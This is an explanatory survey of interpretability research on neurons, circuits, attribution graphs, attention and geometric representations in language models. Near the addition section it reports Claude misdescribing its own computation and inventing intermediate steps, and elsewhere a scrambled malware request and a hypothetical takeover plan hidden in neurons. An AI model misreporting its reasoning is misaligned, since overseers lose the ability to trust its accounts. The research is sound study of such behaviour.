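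Superposition and recursive generalisation make different predictions about later layers. Suppose a neuron is active for both cats and cars. Under superposition, the two share a neuron only because they seldom occur together, so later layers must use other neurons to distinguish them and cancel the wrong reading. Under recursive generalisation, they share it because they are alike in some useful way, so at least some later components should use the neuron in the same way for both. An analyst can check this by following the neuron's output weights and by changing its activation on images of cats and of cars.

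Finding related meanings in a finished model doesn't show which came first or whether one grew out of another, so the growth explanation needs a separate test. Researchers could look for the order in checkpoints saved during training, as they did with the induction circuit.

### From 1.7% to 90%

Cammarata's earlier pessimism came partly from a project he started at OpenAI. In 2023 he and his colleagues had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. As in the later work on SAE features, GPT-4 then used each description to predict the neuron's activations on other passages, and the description was scored by how well the predictions correlated with the real activations. By the project's most generous measure, only about 1.7% of the neurons (roughly 5,200) were interpretable. Just over 1,000 (about 0.3%) scored at least 0.8.

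He has since returned to GPT-2 XL with newer AI tools, and judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. With a sample of that size, chance would typically move the result by only a few percentage points, so how he decided that a neuron had one main meaning matters more. His standard differs from the 2023 score, which measured how well a label predicted activations. A neuron can have one main meaning even if its label predicts many of its activations badly.

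The highest figure comes from Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about 1.6 million neurons. It counts "poles" rather than neurons. A pole is the positive or the negative end of a neuron's activity. A ReLU neuron, like those in microgpt, has only a positive end. In Qwen3 and many other recent models, each neuron has two lists of input weights, g and u, and multiplies two readings of the residual stream x:

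activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, so the first reading, g · x, acts as a gate. If g · x is 3, SiLU outputs about 2.86, which is then multiplied by u · x. If u · x is 2, the activation is about 5.7, and the neuron adds 5.7 times its output weights to the stream. If u · x is −2, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts the same amount. These two cases can occur in quite different texts.

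Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%, which is still between 65,000 and 130,000 poles in a model with 3.3 million. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights, including Kimi K3.

Treating a neuron's two poles separately makes sense because they push the residual stream in opposite directions, but it makes the result look better than counting whole neurons would. A neuron that responds to legal contracts at one pole and cricket scores at the other has two clean poles but two unrelated meanings. If 90% of poles were clean and these were spread at random, 81% of neurons would be clean at both poles, and some of those could still have two unrelated meanings.

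The rise from 1.7% to 90% reflects a different model, unit and standard, as well as better tools. thezvi considers the work a solid contribution but warns that the improvement is not like-for-like. Head Topics notes that the figures also depend on the choice of thresholds. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and has promised a companion paper with details of the language-model experiments. For an independent check, people or models would need to label the same sample without seeing one another's answers, then predict activations on new text. Until that happens, the 70% and 90% figures rest on the informed judgement of one experienced researcher using his own tools.

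### Strong and weak responses

A label based on the passages that activate a neuron most strongly can miss most of what the neuron does. Suppose that over 1,000 tokens a neuron has an activation of 10 on ten tokens, all about bargains, an activation of 2 on 200 tokens about assorted subjects, and zero on the rest. The label "bargains" is correct for all ten of the strongest responses. If an analyst uses it to predict 10 on those tokens and 0 everywhere else, the predictions have a correlation of 0.77 with the real activations, which would have been an excellent score in 2023. But the other 200 tokens account for 400 of the neuron's total activation of 500, so the label leaves four-fifths of what the neuron contributes to the stream unexplained.

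Whether this matters depends on how the model uses the weak activations. They might be noise that later layers don't use, or small contributions from many neurons that determine the answer only when added up. A list of top passages can't distinguish between these cases, but an experimenter could set the weak activations to zero, leave the strong ones unchanged and measure how much worse the model's predictions become.

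*Curve Detectors*, a 2020 article led by Cammarata, helped set a high standard by examining a family of InceptionV1 neurons at every level of activation. The researchers classified images that activated the neurons weakly as well as strongly, and found that the weak responses were to edges and angles. Those responses fit the label, because edges and angles partly resemble curves and the network's method of detecting curves should respond to them a little. They concluded that any secondary function would have to be rare.

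The new claim about language models is weaker because it allows a neuron some small offshoots and some use of its weak activations. It could be true of 90% of poles even if the weak responses don't follow from the strong ones as they do for curves. Many of the labels are also very specific. One neuron, for example, tracks the feeling of being proved right when a cheap purchase works better than an expensive one. For a label this narrow, it is especially important to know what the neuron does in all the text unrelated to shopping.

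Neel Nanda makes a similar complaint. He led the analysis of the network that adds on a circle and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

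### A neuron's part in a computation

Even a perfect label for every neuron would not explain how the neurons work together. In the adding network, an analyst could correctly label a neuron "frequency 14" without realizing that the network adds.

Nanda gives a more alarming example, in which a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one that represents socks. This is possible in a transformer because a later neuron might be active only when both of these are. Cammarata could reply that the later neuron is also readable, and that its label would reveal the combination. That reply works if the plan comes together in one neuron, but not if it is spread over thousands.

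Cammarata sees neurons as more than detectors. In a passage that Hyperdimensional quotes, he describes them as "control flow", a programmer's term for the parts of a program that decide which instructions run next. On this view, the important question is what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out. That is a better question than what a neuron responds to, but it is harder to answer from examples of text because the analyst has to follow the neuron's effects on later layers.

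Independent research gives this part of his case some support. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Describing a computation in terms of neurons therefore doesn't take a longer list of parts than describing it in terms of SAE features. Their method traces circuits directly through the neurons and finds the ones that cause the model's output. This removes one practical reason for preferring SAEs, but it doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning. A neuron with four meanings can still play a clear part in a computation when the input involves only one of them.

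Other researchers objected that the claim was too strong. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review report in which Chris Potts of Stanford University says that the essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. Calling it little more than a hunch is a little harsh, since the V-shape reading makes checkable predictions and the audits, though informal, covered many neurons. His second criticism is stronger, because someone who wants to know whether a model is deceiving its user still has to find the neurons involved, work out how they interact and rule out other routes to the same behaviour.

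Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because Cammarata's is the share of poles for which somebody can name a main function, while Hilton's is a rough guess at how much of the whole computation anybody can explain. Neither Hilton's figure nor the audit is a measurement, but his figure corrects the impression that a model with 90% readable poles is 90% understood.

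Cammarata has accepted some of this, telling MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far, that the news was not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. He is still more hopeful than his critics. In a post quoted in Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #215*, he expects automated researchers to solve interpretability by the time people need it most, and possibly quite soon. He also argues that understanding a whole network may be easier than searching it for one vague concept such as deception, because every label constrains the others. That would help if most labels are right, but if many are slightly wrong, an automated system that uses each label to choose the next could spread the errors just as efficiently.

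### The same picture from two different networks

A year before Cammarata's essay, Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed almost the opposite view in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). They warned that a network can produce exactly the right output while being badly organised inside. They called this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured if the network computes one regularity in several unconnected pieces, and entangled if parts that ought to be independent affect one another.

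Their experiment used networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates as input and outputs the pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel produces the image. An experimenter can draw the response of any hidden neuron in the same way. The resulting picture shows what the neuron does on every possible input, so the experimenter doesn't have to guess from its strongest responses.

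Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. The site showed a set of pictures, a visitor chose the ones they liked, and the program made small random changes to the networks that generated them to produce the next set. Over many generations, visitors arrived at pictures such as a skull, a butterfly and an apple. For each picture, the researchers then used gradient descent to train another network of the same design to reproduce it.

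The two networks had different hidden neurons despite producing nearly identical outputs. In the evolved skull network, many neurons produced recognisable parts of the design, and the network used the skull's left-right symmetry. Changing a single weight could open and close the mouth without distorting the rest of the face. In the trained network, most neurons produced irregular patches, and changing a weight usually distorted the skull in several places at once. Kumar and colleagues suggest that similar disorder in large models may harm their ability to generalise, be creative and keep learning.

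This may not carry over to language models. The trained network had one picture to reproduce and was told the correct colour of every pixel, so representing a face's symmetry helped it little. A language model has to predict text it has never seen, and a mechanism that works in many contexts lowers its loss far more than one that works in a single context. The induction circuit and the circles in the adding network show that gradient descent can find compact, reusable methods. The comparison also favours evolution, because a tidy evolved network had already produced every target picture. Picbreeder's visitors had chosen those networks over many generations, and a network whose parts could vary separately was more likely to yield interesting offspring.

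Even so, the experiment shows that a model can behave correctly and still be badly organised inside. Entanglement would contradict Cammarata's claim, because a neuron that affects several unrelated things does not have one job. Fracture is compatible with his claim, since a model could represent fairness in shopping, sport and court with three separate neurons, each narrow and easy to label but not connected to each other. Cammarata reports that larger models learn narrower neurons and counts this as good news because narrow neurons are easier to recognise. But if the three fairness neurons are fragments of one concept, an analyst who corrects one of them would leave the other two unchanged.

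## What computations have been traced inside large language models?

To explain how a model gets from a prompt to an answer, researchers have to find out which of its parts affect which others. So far they have done this best for short prompts with one-word answers. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) was the first detailed attempt in a model trained on ordinary text. The model was GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

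### The repeated name

Each sentence in the task names two people, repeats one of the names and stops just before the other name should appear. One example begins with Mary and John going to the store and ends with "John gave a drink to". The correct next word is Mary, the indirect object. GPT-2 small gives the correct name a higher score than the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences. The average gap between the two scores is 3.56. Because softmax exponentiates scores, a gap of that size makes Mary about 35 times as likely as John.

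A simple method is to find the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads that carry out roughly this method and sorted them into seven classes.

| Class of head | Works at | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | the word after the first "John" | Copies information about "John" to that word |
| Duplicate-token | the second "John" | Attends to the first "John" and copies its position |
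| Induction | the second "John" | Attends to the word after the first "John" and passes on the same position |
| S-inhibition | "to" | Turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | "to" | Attends to "Mary" and raises its score |
| Negative name mover | "to" | Attends to names and lowers their scores |
| Backup name mover | "to" | Copies the name if the name movers are missing |

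The researchers worked backwards from the output using path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one head sends to a chosen later component without changing its other effects. The replacement activations came from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so they contained no information about which name had occurred twice. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect on the score gap. The researchers then looked for the heads that influenced those heads' queries, and continued back towards the input.

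They also tested what each class of head does. For example, they computed what a name mover would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Some of the details were unexpected. The name movers avoid "John" mainly because of where the first "John" stands in the sentence, and only partly because of the name itself. Researchers who later applied sparse autoencoders to the attention layers reported that the model records whether a name comes before or after "and". The induction heads, which complete repeated text elsewhere, help to pass on a position here, so what a head does in one task is a poor guide to what it does in another.

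To test the whole explanation, Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output on the three-name sentences. The circuit alone kept 87% of the score gap. But when they removed all the name movers from the full model, the gap shrank by only 5%, because eight other heads took over the copying. They suspect this backup behavior comes from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without them.

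The 87% score is weaker evidence than it looks, because a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads scored about as well. A stricter test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then checks whether the two still behave alike. They did when the researchers removed heads at random or a whole class at a time. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left a difference of up to 3.09 between the two, nearly as large as the original gap. The explanation also omits the MLPs. Removing any one of them after the first does little harm, but removing all of them makes the model unable to do the task.

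Still, the explanation led to a correct prediction. If the model depends on detecting which name is repeated, a second mention of Mary should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

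### How to build an attribution graph

This analysis took a lot of work to explain one sentence pattern, and its units were whole heads, which do many different jobs. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method for tracing the computation on any single prompt in terms of features. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small commercial model.

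The method first replaces the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features are easier to label than neurons. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at an average token.

This replacement model makes mistakes, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They run Claude on the prompt, record where every head attends, and hold those attention patterns fixed in the replacement. At each layer and token, they also add an error term equal to the MLP's actual output minus the transcoder's prediction. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as Claude on that prompt. The correction guarantees this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models compute the output in the same way.

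Next comes the graph itself. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the likely next tokens. With attention fixed, only multiplication and addition lie between one feature and the next, so each connection has an exact size:

influence of s on t = activity of s × weight from s to t

total input to t = sum of the influences of all earlier nodes

The weight adds up every direct route from s to t, through the residual stream and through attention heads. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that makes the model output "Austin", so it contributes 2. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 3 and the error terms contribute 5, the total input is 10, and half of it comes from features with readable labels. The other half is unexplained, because nothing in the graph leads into an error term.

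The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections. A program removes the nodes that have little influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explained. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand, such as several that concern Texas.

The remaining graph is a hypothesis about Claude, since it describes the replacement model. To test it, the researchers suppress or activate groups of features in Claude itself and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. They choose the labels and groups before seeing the results. Ameisen and colleagues also checked the method more broadly by removing features one at a time. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing it in the real model. Predictions were reasonably good one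 layer after a change but much worse many layers later.

### Four computations in Claude

When Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", it could have worked out the state first or memorised the phrase. Lindsey and colleagues found a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to lead to "Austin". Suppressing the "Dallas" features made Claude name other state capitals. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the intermediate step affects the answer. The researchers also found a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so Claude uses the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

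The researchers gave Claude the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude wrote the second, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the rhyme to play a part only at the end of the line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". The features also affected earlier words in the line, such as "like", which sets up a comparison. In a random sample of 25 poems, activating a "rabbit" or "green" feature at the line break made Claude end the next line with that word 70% of the time.

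The test can detect planning because the line break comes before Claude writes any of the rhyming line. A feature that makes "rabbit" more likely just before the last word would not be evidence of planning. The researchers found features for planned rhymes at the line break in only about half of the poems they examined. Either Claude often writes without choosing a rhyme in advance, or the transcoder lacks features for many of the words Claude chooses.

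In the third case, Claude gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and the graphs for the three prompts were similar. They contained features for smallness and for opposites that respond in many languages, rather than a separate set for each language, and others that track the language of the prompt. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms from an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym in the right language each time, although the synonym features had to be set to about four times their normal strength. The researchers could also swap "small" for "hot", or one language for another, without disturbing the rest of the computation.

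The sharing is only partial. Of 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to stay in all three simplified graphs. English also seems to be the default, since the shared features have stronger direct connections to English words. In a comparison on a wider range of translated paragraphs, features in the middle layers overlapped most across languages, and they overlapped more in Haiku than in a smaller model.

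The last case may explain why Claude invents some answers. When a user asks a question, features that represent being unable to answer are active by default. Features for familiar people, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, suppress them. The researchers could make Claude invent an answer, or decline a question it could answer, by changing these features by hand. A familiar name can also suppress the default features when Claude lacks the fact it needs. The researchers saw signs of this when Claude made up a paper by an author whose name it recognised.

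### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even in these they explain only a small fraction of what the model does. The examples show that particular mechanisms exist, which is what the researchers claim, but are a poor basis for estimating how often Claude plans ahead or reasons in two steps.

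Error terms sometimes hide the computation. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a request for malware in scrambled spelling and capitals, it refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show where the refusal came from. Features can also be too specific. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. An analyst has to group many narrow features by hand, and the right group may change from prompt to prompt. The graphs also show only active features, so they leave out suppressed features that can matter. For example, a familiar name suppresses the features for being unable to answer, which the researchers discovered by comparing prompts about known and unknown people.

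The most serious omission is attention. Because the method copies the attention patterns from the original model, a graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that position. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude completes with "Sally". The graph connects the first "Sally" to the prediction, but it doesn't show that the head attended to "Sally" because it followed an earlier "Aunt", which the earlier work on induction heads had explained. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows Claude copying the letter B from option B, but not how it picked that option.

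### Why a head looks where it does

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added a way to explain attention. A head computes its query and its key from the residual stream, which a sparse autoencoder can split into features. Multiplying out their dot product then gives one term for every pair of features:

score = sum over all pairs of (a_i × b_j × m_ij) + terms for constants and errors

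Here a_i is the activity of feature i at the current token, b_j is the activity of feature j at the earlier token, and m_ij is how strongly the head's query and key matrices match the two features. A large term partly explains why the head attends to the earlier token.

In the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads matched features at the second "Aunt" with two kinds of features at "Sally", those for any name and those for the name of an aunt or uncle. Removing the aunt-or-uncle features from the keys of these heads made Claude predict common names for aunts instead of Sally. This mechanism seems looser than the induction circuit in small models, because it depends on the kind of name as well as on what followed the last "Aunt". In the multiple-choice question, some heads attended to the option with active "correct answer" features. Suppressing these features on option B and activating them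 on A or C changed Claude's answer to the option where they were activated.

Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on 3% to 10% of the model's heads to get such effects. When they held the attention of all other heads fixed, they needed fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads otherwise compensate for the change, much as the backup name movers do in GPT-2.

The addition makes the graphs more complete but also harder to use. A hundred active features at each of two tokens make 10,000 pairs. Softmax also makes the attention each token receives depend on the scores of the others, so a full explanation of why a head attends to one token has to include why it attends less to the others. Researchers still have to look for these reasons by hand. The method also uses sparse autoencoders at every layer in place of transcoders, so the connections through MLPs are no longer exact sums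 and may hold only for the prompt that produced them.

Other researchers have looked for simpler descriptions. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the few directions that one component writes into a token and that cause a later head to attend to it. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) separates the space where queries and keys interact into a few interpretable parts, such as one for categories of things. It can calculate how much each part contributes to a score and how much of the score remains unexplained. The paper still says the field lacks tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token, so the 2025 method evidently did not solve this problem.

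### Open tools and smaller models

Only Anthropic can make these graphs for Claude, since nobody else has its weights. But in June 2025, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) announced a public version that lets anyone make graphs of open models on the website Neuronpedia. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode then wrote a joint review, *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, which counts more than 7,000 graphs made on the site and reports that several groups had rebuilt the method independently.

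Some of the original findings reappear in much smaller models. Google's Gemma 2 2B, with about 2 billion weights, also gets from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas, again alongside a shortcut. A study of Llama 3.2 1B added a new finding about how the model reads an ambiguous fragment such as "Because the suspect changed the file". The file may be what the suspect changed, or it may begin the next clause, as in "Because the suspect changed the file was discarded". The model has features that mark the end of a clause or the subject of a sentence, and changing them changes how it continues the fragment.

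The choice of replacement can affect the explanation, though. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* returned to a task that others had analysed in GPT-2, completing "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Some of the transcoder's features were useful, such as one that is active only when the first year ends in a number close to 11 and that favours larger numbers. Another favours even numbers after odd ones, which seems useless for the task. The resulting explanation differed somewhat from the earlier one, partly because many of the features were so narrow. Narrow features may belong to GPT-2, but one would also expect them from a transcoder trained with a penalty for using many features at once.

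Arora and colleagues, who trace circuits through a model's own neurons instead of a transcoder, repeated one of the case studies from the Claude paper and got similar results. At least some of these findings therefore don't depend on a trained dictionary. Neuronpedia now also offers public graphs from the OpenMOSS project that include attention.

### How a language model adds

A graph records how a model handled one prompt, so it doesn't directly show a general method. Addition is a good test of how much this matters, because researchers can try all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plot which ones activate a given feature.

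Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude uses several paths at once to add 36 and 59. One path combines "a number near 36" with "a number near 60" to estimate that the sum is near 92. Another deals only with the last digits, and contains a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which leads to "the sum ends in 5". The model combines the paths to reach 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

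When the researchers suppressed the feature for the final 6, Claude answered 98, which is about the right size but ends in 8, the last digit of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the feature for the final 9, it answered 91, although the same reasoning would predict an answer ending in 2, the last digit of 6 + 6. These results are better evidence for two separate paths than for any exact account of how Claude handles the digits.

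The feature for 6 + 9 resembles an entry in a memorised table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why a network needs such an intermediate step. Suppose a single feature tried to detect that a sum equals 5, using only separate contributions g(a) and h(b) from the two numbers. Then

[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

If the feature is active when its input is positive, both brackets on the left must be positive, since 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 equal 5. But then at least one bracket on the right is positive too, so the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The network can avoid this mistake by first detecting narrower combinations and then joining them.

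Claude also uses the same table entry outside arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and adding 36 gives 1995, the year volume 36 appeared. When the researchers replaced the entry with one that adds 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998.

When asked how it added the numbers, Claude left out this process and said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method schools teach. Its training text contains many explanations of that method, so it could learn to explain addition separately from learning to add. In another case, Claude worked backwards from a target answer to invent an intermediate result that would lead to it. A model's account of its steps therefore needs to be checked against its activations.

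Two other groups describe addition in language models differently. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) examined neurons and found a "bag of heuristics". Each neuron follows a rough rule about the size of the numbers or their remainders, and many such rules together favour the correct answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) started from how the model represents numbers and found something like a helix, in which one direction tracks a number's size while circles track its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. In their account, the model adds by rotating around these circles, much like the small network that learned to add with a remainder. The model retained most of its ability to add when they kept only the part of its activations that the helix describes.

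The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to. On a circle that repeats every 10 numbers, consider

cos(2π(n − 5)/10)

The wave cos(2π(n − 5)/10) equals 1 when n ends in 5, and 0.81 when n ends in 4 or 6. A neuron that is active only when this wave is above 0.9 will look like a rule for numbers ending in 5, although its output depends on the position of n on a circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark described neurons as sums of waves with a threshold, and Ameisen and colleagues consider their own features essentially precise and imprecise versions of the same method.

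Lindsey and colleagues go further in the joint review, warning that transcoders may "shatter" such geometry. They explain that training rewards a transcoder for preserving information, but not the shape in which the model stores it. A smooth circle can then come out as a list of separate table entries. On this view, the compact description is the better guide to the general method, and the heuristics show how it handles a particular sum. But the helix doesn't account for some important features that respond to numbers beginning with particular digits, such as 95 or 950 to 959, because waves describe these badly.

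How the model combines the two numbers is still disputed. It may use one operation that works for every pair, or many separately learned combinations that cover most pairs. Removing the feature for 6 + 9 would not settle the question even if the model could still do other sums, because the feature could be one piece of a general operation. A better test would be to train a model on text in which certain pairs of last digits never appear together in a sum. If the model still added those pairs correctly, memorised combinations could not be the whole explanation.

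## Do the representations form maps and models of the world?

A dictionary of features may list one feature for Monday and another for Tuesday, but it doesn't record that Tuesday follows Monday. If a model arranges its features so that the distances between them match such relations, an analyst can learn from the arrangement as well as from the labels. The small network trained on modular addition has such an arrangement, because it places numbers on circles. But modular addition was its only task, so it is weak evidence about models trained on ordinary text.

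### Weekdays in a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for arrangements of this kind in GPT-2 and in Mistral 7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights. They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which tend to split a circle among many features, each covering one stretch and pointing in nearly the same direction as its neighbours. They therefore grouped SAE features by direction and plotted the activations that each group reconstructs. In both models, one group placed the seven days of the week in order around a circle, and another did the same for the twelve months.

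Any two unrelated features also span two dimensions. Engels and colleagues count a group as truly two-dimensional only if no rotation splits it into either two features that vary independently or two that never occur together. They ranked 1,000 groups in GPT-2 by an approximate version of this test, and the circles for days, months and years of the twentieth century came 9th, 28th and 15th. They found few other groups they could interpret, and did not know why.

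To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions right. The researchers fitted a linear map from the activation at the day's name to a point on a circle, then moved that point to another day's position and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day. The position on the circle is therefore nearly enough to determine which day the model uses to answer the question. But having a circle doesn't guarantee that a model can answer correctly. GPT-2 has one and got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right.

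*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers questions about months by adding numbers, not by rotating around the circle. Asked which month is six months after August, it treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14 with the neurons it uses for ordinary sums, and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model usually answered February. Copying from the months question into a sum made it print 14, or sometimes 114. The copied activations also distinguished 9 from 21, which a circle of twelve months cannot do because both mean September.

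Much of this addition depends on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Removing them cut the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. These neurons also use circles, but ones that repeat at intervals such as every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, like those in the helix account of addition. The model uses the circle of months to identify the month in the question, then does the sum with these other circles. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how it gets from 14 to February, and other models may use another method.

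Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly closer to Sunday than "very late on Monday" does, which suggested that the circle of days represents time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving a day halfway to its neighbour changed the model's estimate of a train's time by about a minute at most, while an equally large push in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

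When prompts left the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation moved towards the centre of the circle, along the line for one of the two days, so these prompts didn't fill the gaps between days on the circle either. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. Concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, may behave differently.

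### How text produces a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace these shapes to a regularity in text. How often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the calendar. Simple word-embedding models, such as word2vec, learn only from how often words appear together. Their vectors capture the strongest patterns in a table whose entry for words i and j is approximately

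M(i, j) = log [ P(i and j together) / (P(i) × P(j)) ]

Suppose that for months this entry depends only on the interval, so that M(i, j) = C(i − j), with the same value in both directions. Multiplying the table by a wave that goes once around the year then returns the same wave, apart from a scale factor λ:

sum over j of C(i − j) × cos(2πj/12) = λ × cos(2πi/12)

The same holds for the sine. If these slow waves have the largest λ, the two main coordinates of month i are the cosine and sine of 2πi/12, so the months lie on a circle. For historical years, which don't wrap around, the same reasoning gives a rippled curve. For places, it gives vectors from which a linear formula can recover latitude and longitude.

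The predicted shapes match both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of large language models. The shapes remain when the researchers remove every sentence that mentions two months, because the use of many other words also varies with the time of year. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the proof to other symmetries, including one between musical chords that produces the circle of fifths.

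This explains how GPT-2 can represent the weekdays in a circle but be unable to calculate with it. Similarly, a map of cities found in a model's activations is real, but the model could have learned it because writers tend to mention nearby places together, without ever using it to plan a route.

### Counting characters on a curve

The best example of a large model calculating with such a shape is how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. Many documents break their lines at a fixed width, so a model has to predict a new line when the next word won't fit. Its input is tokens rather than characters, so it isn't given the length of a line directly. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) explains how Claude does it. In one prompt, lines are limited to 50 characters, and the last line has reached 42 with the word "called". The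 word "tin" would bring it to 46, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so Claude starts a new line.

The researchers averaged the activations for every count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. A sparse dictionary describes the same curve with ten features, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. When the researchers replaced the part of the activation that holds the count with the average for another count, it changed whether Claude started a new line.

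A curve in a few dimensions can keep neighbouring counts distinct using vectors of roughly equal length. It also lets an attention head compare two counts by rotating one of them. On a straight line, the vectors for high counts would have to be very long to keep 150 positions far enough apart. Giving each count its own dimension would use up 150 dimensions.

The head compares the current count i with the line width k, which Claude stores at the end of an earlier line. In a simplified version with a circle in two dimensions, the score is

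score = cos(θ × (k − i − s))

where θ is the angle between neighbouring counts and s is how far the head's query and key matrices rotate one curve against the other. The score is highest when exactly s characters remain. With a width of 50 and s = 5, the head attends most strongly to the earlier line break at count 45. In Claude, the vectors for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 in the residual stream. After the head's matrices have acted on them, the matching pairs have a similarity of almost 1.

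One such head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so Claude combines several heads with different rotations. Later layers place the remaining space and the length of the likely next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. A boundary fitted to the averages correctly ranks a place where the line should break against one where it should not 91% of the time.

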